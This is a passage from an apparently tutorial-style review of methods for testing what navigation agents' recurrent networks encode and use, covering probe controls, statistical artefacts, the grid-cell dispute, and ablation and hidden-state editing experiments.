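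The objection about the error signal seems misplaced, because fitting the decoders left the networks' weights unchanged and the search for place-like units didn't involve the decoders. The third reviewer's point about controls is more important, and it applies equally to navigation agents. Place-like units in a random network set a baseline that the trained agent has to exceed, though they don't make the agent's units meaningless.

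The agent's movements also affect that level. *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) trained a model on what a simulated animal would see, with no navigation task. The model learned features that change slowly over time and then made them sparse. Whether it developed place, head-direction or view cells depended only on how the animal moved.

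### The gap between trained and untrained

An untrained recurrent network retains past inputs as well as responding to the present one. Without gates or other non-linearities, its update is $h_t = W h_{t-1} + U o_t$, where $W$ and $U$ are random matrices. Substituting the same equation for $h_{t-1}$, then for $h_{t-2}$ and so on, gives

$$h_t = U o_t + W U o_{t-1} + W^2 U o_{t-2} + \dots$$

The hidden state still contains every past observation, multiplied by a power of $W$. If these powers shrink slowly, a decoder can recover observations from many steps ago. Suppose the input is the agent's velocity and one unit keeps 99% of its previous value at each step. A velocity from 50 steps ago still counts 61% as much as the current one, so even without training, the unit approximates the sum of recent velocities, which is the agent's recent displacement.

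The evidence for learning is therefore the difference in decoding accuracy between the trained network and the untrained control. For example, the accuracy of the floor plans decoded from the blind agent is informative only when compared with the accuracy of plans decoded from an untrained memory.

The size of the gap between the trained and random networks depends on how the researcher builds the control. Both networks should receive the same inputs, which requires replaying the trained agent's actions. The random network should also retain information for about as long as the trained one. With typical starting weights, a GRU's gates are about half open, so an old input's influence roughly halves at each step and falls to about 1% or less after ten steps. A trained agent could beat this control by having a longer memory, regardless of what it stores. Adjusting the gates' biases so that the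 random network forgets more slowly makes the control stricter.

As with the collision probe, researchers should scale every unit to the same variance before fitting and choose the penalty on large weights separately for each network. They should also test several random networks, since any single one may be unusually good or bad.

A clear gap between the trained and untrained networks shows that training improved decoding, but not that learning to navigate was the cause. The object-recognition networks also gave better decoding after training on photographs, even though that training gave them no information about the room. To isolate the effect of learning to navigate, the researcher also needs a network trained on the agent's observations for a different task.

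### Slow signals

An agent's position hardly changes from one step to the next, and its hidden state may also drift slowly. Two slow signals often rise and fall together for a while by chance. Because neighbouring steps are nearly identical, a long recording also contains much less evidence than the same number of independent steps would.

Let $a$ be the lag-one autocorrelation of a unit's activity, meaning the correlation between its values at neighbouring steps, and $b$ the same for a position coordinate. Suppose the autocorrelations fade to $a^k$ and $b^k$ over $k$ steps. If the two signals are unrelated, the variance of the correlation $r$ measured between them over $N$ steps is approximately

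$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} (ab)^{|k|} = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}$$

With independent samples the variance would be about $1/N$, so the recording is worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent samples. For $N = 10{,}000$ and $a = b = 0.99$, this effective sample size is about 100. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of 0.1, and about one in 20 is stronger than 0.2 in either direction. A researcher who treated all 10,000 steps as independent would expect a standard deviation of 0.01 and take a correlation of 0.2 as overwhelming evidence.

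The loss of effective sample size depends on the product $ab$, so it is serious only if both signals change slowly. If a variable has no autocorrelation ($b = 0$), the effective sample size is the full $N$. This artefact is therefore much more likely to affect position than a brief event such as a collision.

The formula assumes that autocorrelation fades steadily, which fails for an agent that walks in circles. Controls made from the recordings themselves don't need this assumption. One is to shift a unit's activity in time relative to the agent's position, moving the steps that run off the end back to the beginning. The shift preserves the slow drift in each signal but breaks the link between them. The researcher recomputes the score for many shifts. If $m$ of $n$ shifts score at least as high as the real alignment, the p-value is

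$$p = \frac{m+1}{n+1}$$

Short shifts don't work because the agent is still near its original position, so an episode of 200 steps allows few useful shifts. Shifts also fail when they match a regular pattern of movement. If an agent circles the water maze every 50 steps, the positions after a 50-step shift match the original ones.

The other control swaps episodes, pairing the hidden states from one with the positions from another. Wijmans and colleagues fitted their baseline decoders this way. A hundred episodes provide plenty of pairings. In a T-shaped maze, though, elapsed time largely determines position, so even swapped episodes may give a high score. That score measures how much of the result comes from elapsed time alone. Only the amount by which the unswapped score exceeds it is evidence that the unit responds to place in a particular episode.

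Time shifts and swaps test whether a relationship is real, but a comparison with an untrained network is still necessary to help establish whether training produced it. A place-like unit in an untrained vision network could easily pass a time-shift test, because its activity does follow the view, and the view depends on place.

Testing many units produces chance findings even if each test is sound. With 512 units and a 5% threshold, about 26 would pass by chance alone. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that lowers the threshold to about 0.0001, and reaching a p-value that low takes more than 10,000 shifts.

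Another method takes less computation. It applies each shift to all units at once and records only the highest score that any unit reaches. A unit counts as spatial if its real score is higher than 95% of these recorded scores. A few hundred shifts are usually enough, and the method accounts for units that carry the same signal. Any correction should cover every test the researchers ran. For example, testing 512 units in each of five layers for three variables makes 7,680 tests.

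### Probes that memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with a similar problem in language models. A probe that identifies nouns may find this information in the model's activations, or it may only recognise individual words and memorise which are nouns. Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have encoded these labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them. They defined selectivity as

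$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Linear and non-linear probes identified parts of speech about equally well, but the non-linear ones were much better at learning random labels and so were less selective.

In the water maze, one could divide the box into 10 by 10 squares and train a probe to predict which quadrant the agent is in. For the control task, each square gets one of four labels at random, with 25 squares per label. Suppose a linear probe gets 90% of the quadrants and 45% of the random labels right, while a non-linear probe gets 93% and 85%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is then 45 points for the linear probe and 8 for the non-linear one. The non-linear probe's slightly better result on quadrants is weak evidence of how the network organises space, since this probe can learn almost any assignment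 of labels to squares.

A language model receives each word as input, but an agent that isn't told its position may have to infer it. To predict a square's random label, the probe has to identify the square from the agent's hidden state, so success on the control task is itself evidence that the state contains precise position.

The random-label control is more useful in a fixed building, where a probe can infer the walls from the agent's position. If the probe learns random labels as well as it learns walls, its success with walls is not evidence that the agent remembers them. The control is pointless in new buildings, because the probe cannot predict random labels for places it has never seen.

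Even a linear probe can memorise many labels if the hidden state is large. With $n$ inputs, a linear classifier can fit almost any random two-way labelling of noticeably fewer than $2n$ points, if the points have no special alignment. For 512 units that limit is about 1,000 points, more than the 900 squares of a 30 by 30 heatmap. The hidden state varies between visits to the same square, which makes memorising harder. But the blind agent's memory holds 3,072 numbers, so it's worth measuring selectivity for linear probes too, perhaps with fewer inputs or a stronger penalty.

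The variety of a network's activity can also affect a linear fit. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, examined published scores for how well different networks predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice. They compared these scores with each network's participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2}$$

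where $\lambda_r$ is the variance of the activity along its $r$-th principal direction. If the activity varies equally in four directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 4. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse data better, possibly just because they gave the regression more to work with. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence. Their data concern brains, but a trained agent could likewise beat an untrained one because its activity is more varied, so the ratio is worth reporting for both.

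A linear probe can also be too weak. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain that a network can encode many more positions by reusing its units in different combinations, but that decoding them requires a non-linear step. For example, suppose a track has positions numbered 0 to 14. Three units take turns being active, each at every third position, and five other units take turns in the same way, each at every fifth position. The two units active at any position identify it exactly, but the best linear decoder for the position number explains only a seventh of its variance.

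It helps to fit both linear and non-linear probes to trained and untrained networks. If the non-linear probe beats the linear one by the same margin in both networks, the improvement probably comes from the probe rather than from training. A larger margin in the trained network would suggest that training produced a code that a linear probe can't fully decode.

### The grid-cell dispute

Dorrell and Whittington had in mind the codes of grid cells, which were also the subject of a long dispute about researchers' choices. Many researchers think grid cells support path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. The cells come in groups called modules. All cells in a module fire on the same triangular lattice, shifted by different amounts. If one cell is active and the animal steps north, the next active cell is the one whose lattice is shifted one step north, wherever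 the animal is. An animal has several modules, and the lattice spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 recurrent units to output its coordinates from its speed and direction. They also penalised high activity and large input and output weights. Some units' activity formed lattices across the arena, while others responded to borders or in bands. The lattices depended on the arena's shape. They were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rats' grid cells usually have triangular lattices even in a square box.

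In the same year, Banino, Barry and colleagues, in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, trained an LSTM network to path-integrate by predicting the activity of simulated place cells. They found grid-like units in the layer after the LSTM, then built the network into a larger agent that learned to navigate to goals by reinforcement learning. DeepMind (2018), where most of the team worked, described the units as "strikingly similar" to biological grid cells. But the units first appeared in training with prescribed targets, so they are not evidence that reward alone produces grid-like units.

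Banino and colleagues' units may not have been very grid-like. The usual grid score is high if a heatmap's pattern matches itself after a 60-degree rotation but not after a 30-degree one. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that the units scored no higher than smoothed random noise. When a wall was removed and the simulated animal walked past the old boundary, the units usually kept the values they had at the boundary, unlike real grid cells.

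#### Why targets can produce grids

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had already proposed a theory of when lattices appear. In all these networks, the hidden units have to produce the target activity through a single layer of weights. Let $P$ be the matrix of target activities, with one row per place, and let $g$ be the map of one hidden unit. The simplest version of the problem is

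$$\min_g \lVert P - g g^\top P \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } g^\top g = 1$$

The best $g$ is the leading eigenvector of $PP^\top$, a matrix that measures how similar the targets are at each pair of places. If this similarity depends only on the displacement between the places, the eigenvectors are approximately waves across the floor.

Which wave wins depends on the targets. Suppose the similarity is a Gaussian of height $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$, minus a wider one of height $\alpha_I$ and width $\sigma_I$. In one dimension, the Fourier transform peaks at the wave number $k^*$ given by

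$$(k^*)^2 = \frac{2}{\sigma_I^2-\sigma_E^2}\,\ln\frac{\alpha_I\sigma_I^3}{\alpha_E\sigma_E^3}$$

provided the logarithm is positive. The waves are $2\pi/k^*$ apart, so doubling both widths doubles their spacing. Without the second Gaussian, the peak is at zero and there is no repeating pattern, at least in a large arena.

On a two-dimensional floor, waves in different directions do equally well, so the network may mix them into an irregular pattern. Requiring activity to be non-negative favours three waves 60 degrees apart, which add up to a triangular lattice. Sorscher and colleagues' simulations with three architectures matched this prediction. Broad targets gave square lattices, targets with an inhibitory surround gave irregular patterns, and combining those targets with the non-negativity constraint gave triangular lattices.

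#### The objection

Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) trained over 11,000 networks to measure how often grid-like units appear under different architectures, activation functions, optimisers and targets. They concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before. They counted a network as successful at path integration if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8. Most networks succeeded at path integration, but few had any such unit.

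Grid-like units appeared when the training target was a difference of softmaxes, in which each Gaussian is first normalised across all target units, but not when the targets were coordinates or plain Gaussian place cells. Earlier papers had described their targets as a difference of Gaussians of equal height, but their code used the softmax version. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the targets as described, the grids disappeared. One of 1,086 runs with other differences of Gaussians, chosen from the range where the theory predicts lattices, did better than the softmax version, but two runs with the same settings as that one and different random seeds did poorly.

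Even the successful networks had only one module, and the width of the targets determined its spacing. Real place cells vary in width and often have several fields. When the team gave the targets these properties, the networks still tracked position accurately but had no grid-like units. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete explained that relaxing any of the requirements on the output units made a network much less able to produce grid cells, although it could still solve the task.

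#### The replies

The highlights of Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 paper kept the link to path integration, but its short summary also listed outputs with an inhibitory surround as essential. Sorscher and colleagues answered the objection in a separate response, which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues describe and dispute in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). According to that account, Sorscher and colleagues read the objection as a charge of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that their theory already covered the new results. They also released code in which Gaussian targets produced square lattices.

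Schaeffer and colleagues found that those lattices depended on dropout, the random silencing of units during training. Reducing dropout removed the lattices without harming path integration, as did changing the learning rate or the optimiser. In further experiments with Gaussian targets between 5 and 50 centimetres wide, grid scores were no better than those of smoothed noise. The two groups also disagreed about whether softmax targets work over a range of widths. Sorscher and colleagues had shown results for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues tested 8 to 20 and found the grids sensitive to width.

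Their strongest argument is that the theory does not refer to movement. Simple networks that only reproduce their input can develop grid-like units without a velocity signal if they are trained on the right targets. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) also reports grid-like units in a network without memory that finds paths from images. In its tests of an LSTM agent, the learning rate and the limit on gradient size mattered most. So a grid-like unit in an agent is not enough to show that the agent path-integrates.

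Dorrell and Whittington nevertheless see a role for path integration. Training on the targets alone gives lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart, while adding path integration aligns them as in a real module. They take the unrealistic place-cell targets more seriously than the sensitivity to settings, which they do not consider fatal because the brain could have the right settings. They know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution, one of them their own. Both stop rewarding the network for further separating the codes for two places once those codes are distinct enough.

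The most reasonable reading of the dispute seems to be that path integration helps explain why the lattices in a module line up, but rarely produces lattices on its own. Dorrell and Whittington also report that band-like units seem to do the path integration in standard trained networks, and that these networks can still do it without their grid units.

#### Grid and place cells together

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) avoids the disputed targets. Its network of 2,048 units learns to predict the next sensory observation from a noisy, partly masked one, without receiving its position or place-cell targets. After training, 307 units were place-like and 58 were grid-like.

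The second number, a count of units with a grid score above 0.3, depends heavily on that threshold. Lowering it to 0.1 raises the count to 542. Across ten random seeds, the stricter threshold gave an average of 30 grid-like units with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units stayed close to 299. The paper's sweep over 1,000 combinations of noise, masking and decay used the looser threshold. Place-like units appeared in almost every combination, but grid-like units appeared mostly with high noise and did not appear with heavy masking.

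The result also depends on the network's design. Letting each unit both excite and inhibit others reduced the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3. With a learnable bias, none passed the usual criteria. Both types still emerged without the motion input, presumably because the network can infer the agent's movement from successive observations.

These results show that grid-like units do not require place-cell targets with a surround, but the units may still depend on particular settings. One such setting is how quickly the sensory observations change across the floor, which the researchers chose. Varying this rate would show whether it determines the lattice spacing, as the target width did in the earlier networks. Smoothed noise would be a useful baseline for the looser threshold.

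### Checks in order of cost

1. **Use the existing recordings.** Calculate the effective sample size, then repeat the analysis with shifted or swapped episodes and correct for every unit, layer and variable tested.
2. **Vary the scoring.** Move the thresholds and run smoothed noise through the same procedure.
3. **Fit more probes.** Compare linear and non-linear probes on the real labels, random labels for each place, and the current observation alone.
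4. **Record from untrained networks.** Replay the same trajectories to several random networks, including some with a long memory.
5. **Train more agents.** Start with new random seeds and the same settings. Then change the settings, remove any auxiliary targets, and train a network on the same observations for another task.

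## Testing whether the agent uses what was found

Even an accurate probe that passes every check shows only that the hidden state contains some information. To find out whether the agent uses it, a researcher has to change the hidden state and compare the agent's behaviour with a prediction. These interventions range from clearing the whole memory to rewriting a single fact in it.

### Why decodable information may go unused

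The blind agent's final layer scores each of the four actions using the 512 outputs of the top LSTM layer. The agent's whole memory has 3,072 numbers, so at any one step it could change in at least 3,068 independent directions without affecting the choice of action. A probe can find a past position or a wall along any of these directions.

Information in the hidden state that doesn't affect the current action may still affect a later one, because each LSTM update mixes the old memory into the new one. Researchers therefore have to run an intervention for many steps before concluding that it had no effect. Some information may never affect an action, since even untrained networks retain past inputs, and training doesn't necessarily remove information the agent doesn't use.

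The memory transplant between blind agents doesn't show whether the first agent uses the information found in its memory either, because the researchers trained the second agent to use the memory it received. The interventions below test the original network without retraining it, except for one comparison with agents trained from the start to use short memories.

### Limiting the blind agent's memory

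The crudest test is to limit the agent's memory to the latest $k$ observations. When Wijmans and colleagues did this to the blind agent, it almost always failed at $k = 1$ and kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000.

The failure at $k = 1$ shows only that the agent needs some memory. A single observation gives it the direction of the goal but not whether its last step hit a wall, so it could push against the same obstacle until time runs out. The improvement at large $k$ is more interesting, but it is hard to interpret where it stops. The memory limit has no effect until an episode lasts longer than $k$ steps. The longest test routes are 30 metres, and an agent with 63% path efficiency would walk about 48 metres to complete one. At the average pace of 89.1 metres per 1,000 steps, that takes about 540 steps. A limit of 1,000 would therefore affect only episodes in which the agent wandered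 unusually far, and performance might level off there because few episodes last longer.

Truncation also puts the agent in an unfamiliar condition. In training, its memory was empty only at the start of an episode, when its position reading was zero. After truncation, its memory is empty but the reading may be many metres from zero. Wijmans and colleagues add that the agent might not have chosen the same actions if it had started where the window begins. Some failures at small $k$ may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from missing information.

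Agents trained from the start with a fixed memory span avoid the mismatch. They outperform the truncated agent at the same $k$, so unfamiliarity explains part of its poor performance. The remaining gap between a span of 256 steps and unlimited memory suggests that older observations are useful, but the comparison is confounded because a longer span also multiplies the effective amount of data in each training update, which can harm learning. Wijmans and colleagues suspect this is why performance did not always rise with the span.

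### Erasing a robot's memory

Janny and colleagues cleared the Naver robot's memory at intervals while it drove through a real building. They normally clear it when the robot's sensors place it within 2 metres of the goal, so they tested both extra resets and no resets. The last column of the table divides SPL by the success rate, which gives the average path efficiency of the successful episodes.

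| When the memory is cleared | Success | SPL | Path efficiency when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 32.3% | 81% |
| Near the goal only | 100% | 63.3% | 63% |
| Near the goal and every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% | 69% |
| Near the goal and every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% | 75% |
| Near the goal and every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% | 75% |

Memory helps the robot while it is travelling to its goal. Janny and colleagues report that when its memory is reset often, the robot can't remember which areas it has explored and gets stuck. The last column fits this explanation, since successful routes were more efficient with frequent resets, presumably because the robot failed the episodes that required a search and still completed the direct ones.

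Memory harms the robot's performance near the goal. Janny and colleagues link this to the goal's coordinates, which stay fixed relative to the starting point, and think that a fresh memory helps the robot over the last metre and keeps it from stopping too early. But each reset also makes the robot's current position the new starting point and redefines the goal's coordinates to match, because the cleared memory would not fit the old ones. The rise from 40% to 100% could therefore come from the simpler coordinates as well as from the loss of old memories.

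These results come from a small number of episodes, and the exact number is unclear. Janny and colleagues label all five results as coming from 14 episodes, but 85%, 80%, 75% and 40% match whole numbers of successes in 20 episodes, not 14. The row with 100% may come from a different set. In four runs of 20 episodes each, the robot averaged 92.5% success. Compared with that average, a reset every 30 seconds led to only one or two more failures per 20 episodes.

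With its memory reset every 3 seconds, the robot could remember at most about nine decisions, and it still succeeded in three quarters of episodes. The blind agent could not have done this, but the robot can see the walls. Most of its routes seem to need little memory of the distant past. The test can't show what the robot remembers on the other routes, because each reset erases all of its memory at once.

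### Removing units

A more selective intervention removes only the units that seem to encode a particular fact. The researcher holds those units at a constant value at every step while the agent runs as usual. Zero is a common choice, but it can be far outside a unit's normal range. The unit's average activity also removes its variation and disturbs the network less. The researcher then removes the same number of other units, preferably equally active ones, and compares the two drops in performance.

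Testing units one at a time can make it look as if none of them matters when several carry the same information. Suppose an agent in the shortcut maze has three units that are each 1 if it remembers an open gap and 0 otherwise, and it heads for the gap if their sum is above 0.5. Setting any one or two of them to zero changes nothing, because one active unit is enough. Setting all three to zero makes the agent take the long way every time.

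Liu and Borisyuk proposed removing the landmark-sensitive units from their shortcut-maze agents but did not test this. If the agents use these units to decide about the gap, removing them should reduce shortcut use without impairing their use of the long route. A general loss of skill would be much weaker evidence. Dwivedi and colleagues removed units from a recurrent navigator and found that removing those related to target visibility had a larger effect than removing random ones. Luo and colleagues removed units only from a decoder's inputs, which leaves the network unchanged and so does not test whether the agent uses those units.

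*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger removal experiment on an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a wrong push may make the level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board and is not a navigator in the usual sense, but it learned by reinforcement learning and has a recurrent memory. The memory has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board.

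Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 of them path channels, which are active on squares where the agent or a box will later move in a certain direction. To erase what a channel had carried over from earlier steps, they set its previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the observation.

Removing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Removing the memory of only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered it by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends much more on what the path channels store than on what the other channels store.

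The network uses at least some of the other 37 channels, despite their small effect. Eight of them encode the agent's next move, and when Taufeeque and colleagues edited these directly to produce a different move, the agent made that move about 99% of the time. Clearing their memory has little effect because the network can compute the next move again at every step.

### The smallest edit that changes a readout

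Removing information from the hidden state tests whether the agent needs it, while editing that information tests the more specific prediction that the agent will act on the new content. For example, if a probe decodes the agent's position, a researcher can change the hidden state until the probe gives a different position. If the agent uses this information, it should then act as if it were at the new position.

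Suppose the probe's readout is $y = w \cdot h + b$ and the researcher wants it to be $y^*$. The change $\delta$ to the hidden state has to satisfy

$$w \cdot \delta = y^* - y$$

Many changes do this. Any of them can be split into a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it. The second part has no effect on the readout and only makes the change larger, so the smallest change has the form $\delta = a\,w$. Substituting this gives $a\,|w|^2 = y^* - y$, and therefore

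$$\delta = \frac{w\,(y^* - y)}{|w|^2}$$

For $w = (3, 4)$, $|w|^2$ is 25, so the smallest change that moves the readout from 2 to 7 is $\delta = (3, 4) \times 5/25 = (0.6, 0.8)$. This raises the readout by $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. For two position coordinates, the probe has a matrix $W$ with two rows, and the smallest change is $W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1}(y^* - y)$, as long as neither row is a multiple of the other.

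Any large enough disturbance can alter an agent's behaviour, so the edit needs a control, usually a change of the same length in a random direction. With 512 units, such a change typically moves the readout only about 4% as far as the real edit. If the agent turns round just as often after random changes, the edit's effect is not evidence that the agent uses position. Random directions can be too easy a control, however, because the network may respond weakly to patterns that never occur in its activity. Writing in a real but wrong position is a stricter control because it moves the hidden state in a direction the network normally uses.

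The smallest edit can also differ from the change that a real move produces. Suppose one unit's activity is position plus noise, and a second unit contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so $w = (1, -1)$. To raise the decoded position by 1, the formula gives $\delta = (0.5, -0.5)$, whereas a real move of the same size would change the units by $(1, 0)$. If the policy uses only the first unit, the edited agent acts as if it had moved half as far as intended, although the decoded position changes by the full distance. In this case, it would be better to add the average difference between hidden states recorded at the two positions.

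### Rewriting a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited the plans of a Sokoban agent that has the same type of recurrent network. They first fitted linear probes to the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Both could also predict "never". Together, the predictions for all squares look like a route drawn on the board. The probes were much more accurate than probes that received the board itself as input.

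Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a longer one. The agent normally took the short one. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent or box had passed it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used the weights of randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes.

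| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and some random probes did far better than others. The 56.2% success rate for the box's route in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it would seem without this control. The third-layer results are much more convincing.

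An agent could take the long route just because the "never" edits kept it off the short one, without adopting the direction written on the other squares. Bush and colleagues tested this by leaving those edits out. Success fell much more for the agent's routes than for the box's routes, so the box results are better evidence that the written direction itself guides the agent. In the examples they show, the plan decoded after four steps also followed the new route, including squares they had not edited. This suggests that the network used the edit to build a plan rather than just following it one square at a time.

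Edits that were too weak or too strong failed. A weak edit leaves the original plan in place, and a strong one pushes the hidden state outside the range that occurred in training. Researchers should therefore tune the strength, using levels that don't count towards the final score.

### Why an edit can fail

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test of similar probes. They used ordinary difficult levels instead of specially designed ones and edited only the square that the agent, box or target currently occupied. Their edit, a version of the smallest change derived above, raises the readout for the desired direction to a set level if it isn't already there. For the direction probes, it also sets the readouts for the other answers to zero.

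Probe accuracy is measured by F1, a score that is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The next column gives the share of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The last column uses a looser criterion, counting a case as a success if any of the available alternatives worked.

| Decoded fact | F1 | Edits that worked | At least one alternative worked |
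|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but editing its readout almost never changed which box the agent moved. Later work on path channels shows that it would be premature to conclude from this that the agent doesn't use this information or its own planned direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent-movement channels directly, the generous success rate for the agent's direction rose from 20.7% to 53.2%, while the rate for the boxes rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%.

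They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that varied with the plan but did not drive the agent's actions. Part of any edit based on such a probe therefore changes the wrong channels, as in the example with the two noisy units. Even 53.2% may be too low, because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

Bush and colleagues' edits changed the agent's route far more often than the 7.1% in the earlier study, even though both teams decoded nearly the same fact. But Bush and colleagues used simple levels, edited several squares and repeated the edits at every step. After an edit to one square, the rest of the hidden state still contains the old plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this contradiction causes some of their failures, and they found that the network usually returned to a better plan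 once they stopped editing. Some edits also directed the agent towards a move that would have ruined the level, and the agent avoided it.

A failed edit is weak evidence that the agent ignores the information. The edit may have had the wrong direction or strength, or the network may have restored the old content from another part of its memory or from its next observation. The last problem would be severe for the blind agent, because an edit to its current position would conflict with its position sensor one step later. A remembered obstacle would be a better target. A failure is stronger evidence if the same method succeeds for another fact in the same network, as it did for the direction of the boxes, but the result for the agent's direction shows that the edit may still be at fault.

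### Reading a position and rewriting it

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) changed a simulated taxi's position as represented inside a transformer. The model had learned from random routes through Manhattan to predict the next turn, rather than to earn rewards, and as a transformer it has no recurrent hidden state. It receives the taxi's origin, destination and past turns, but never its current position. The researchers looked for that position in the vector of 1,600 numbers that the model passes from layer to layer.

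For each intersection $v$, they averaged the vectors recorded there and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gives a direction $u_v$. Choosing the intersection with the nearest average identified the taxi's position in 99.7% of cases on new rides. They then picked two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are both one move from the destination but require different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at $X$, they changed the vector once, in one layer:

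$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the model uses this information as its position, it should now choose the move that leads from $T$ to the destination. It did so in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with 0.0% without an edit and 8.0% with the directions of random intersections. Directions from a linear probe succeeded in at most 59.0% of cases, even though the probe had identified the position almost as well. This is another sign that the best direction for decoding a fact is not always the best one for changing it.

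Beckmann and colleagues chose the layer and the strength of the edit using the same 200 cases, so 93.0% is probably somewhat too high. But they also applied the chosen settings to all 24,877 suitable cases, which covered 4,202 intersections. At 94.0% of the intersections, the edit succeeded in more than half of the cases. The average probability of the correct move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%.

This success is much more informative than an accurate probe, because the model made the move that the new position called for, which general damage would rarely produce. The test covers only one move, though, so it doesn't show that the model would complete a longer route from $T$. It also doesn't show how much the model normally depends on this position signal, since an edit can have a strong effect even if the model usually has other information to use.

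Removal can help answer the last question. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the vector space in which the angle encodes the direction of the destination. They removed the part of the vector in this plane and let the model drive. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%, while removing a random plane left it at 94%. About 99.5% of the moves were still legal, so the model could still follow the streets but no longer headed reliably for its destination. When they instead set the angle to a chosen direction at every move, the taxi travelled in that direction with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

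An edit can even improve performance. When Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This improvement is hard to explain as a side effect of disturbing the network.

A linear probe on the same model also recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections outside its fitting data almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.988$), and far better than a probe on an untrained model. Beckmann and colleagues did not edit these coordinates, and they say explicitly that they haven't shown that the model uses them.

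In a similar test, Hawes and Nolan held a recurrent agent's location signal at a value far from the reward zone, and the agent no longer stopped. In the shortcut maze, the obvious fact to rewrite is whether the gap is open. A researcher could wait until the agent has seen the open gap and turned away, then change the hidden state until a probe decodes the gap as closed. If the agent uses this information, it should take the long route, at least until the gap comes back into view. An edit of the same size to the decoded heading would be a suitable control, because it might disrupt the agent's navigation but shouldn't specifically send it along the long route.
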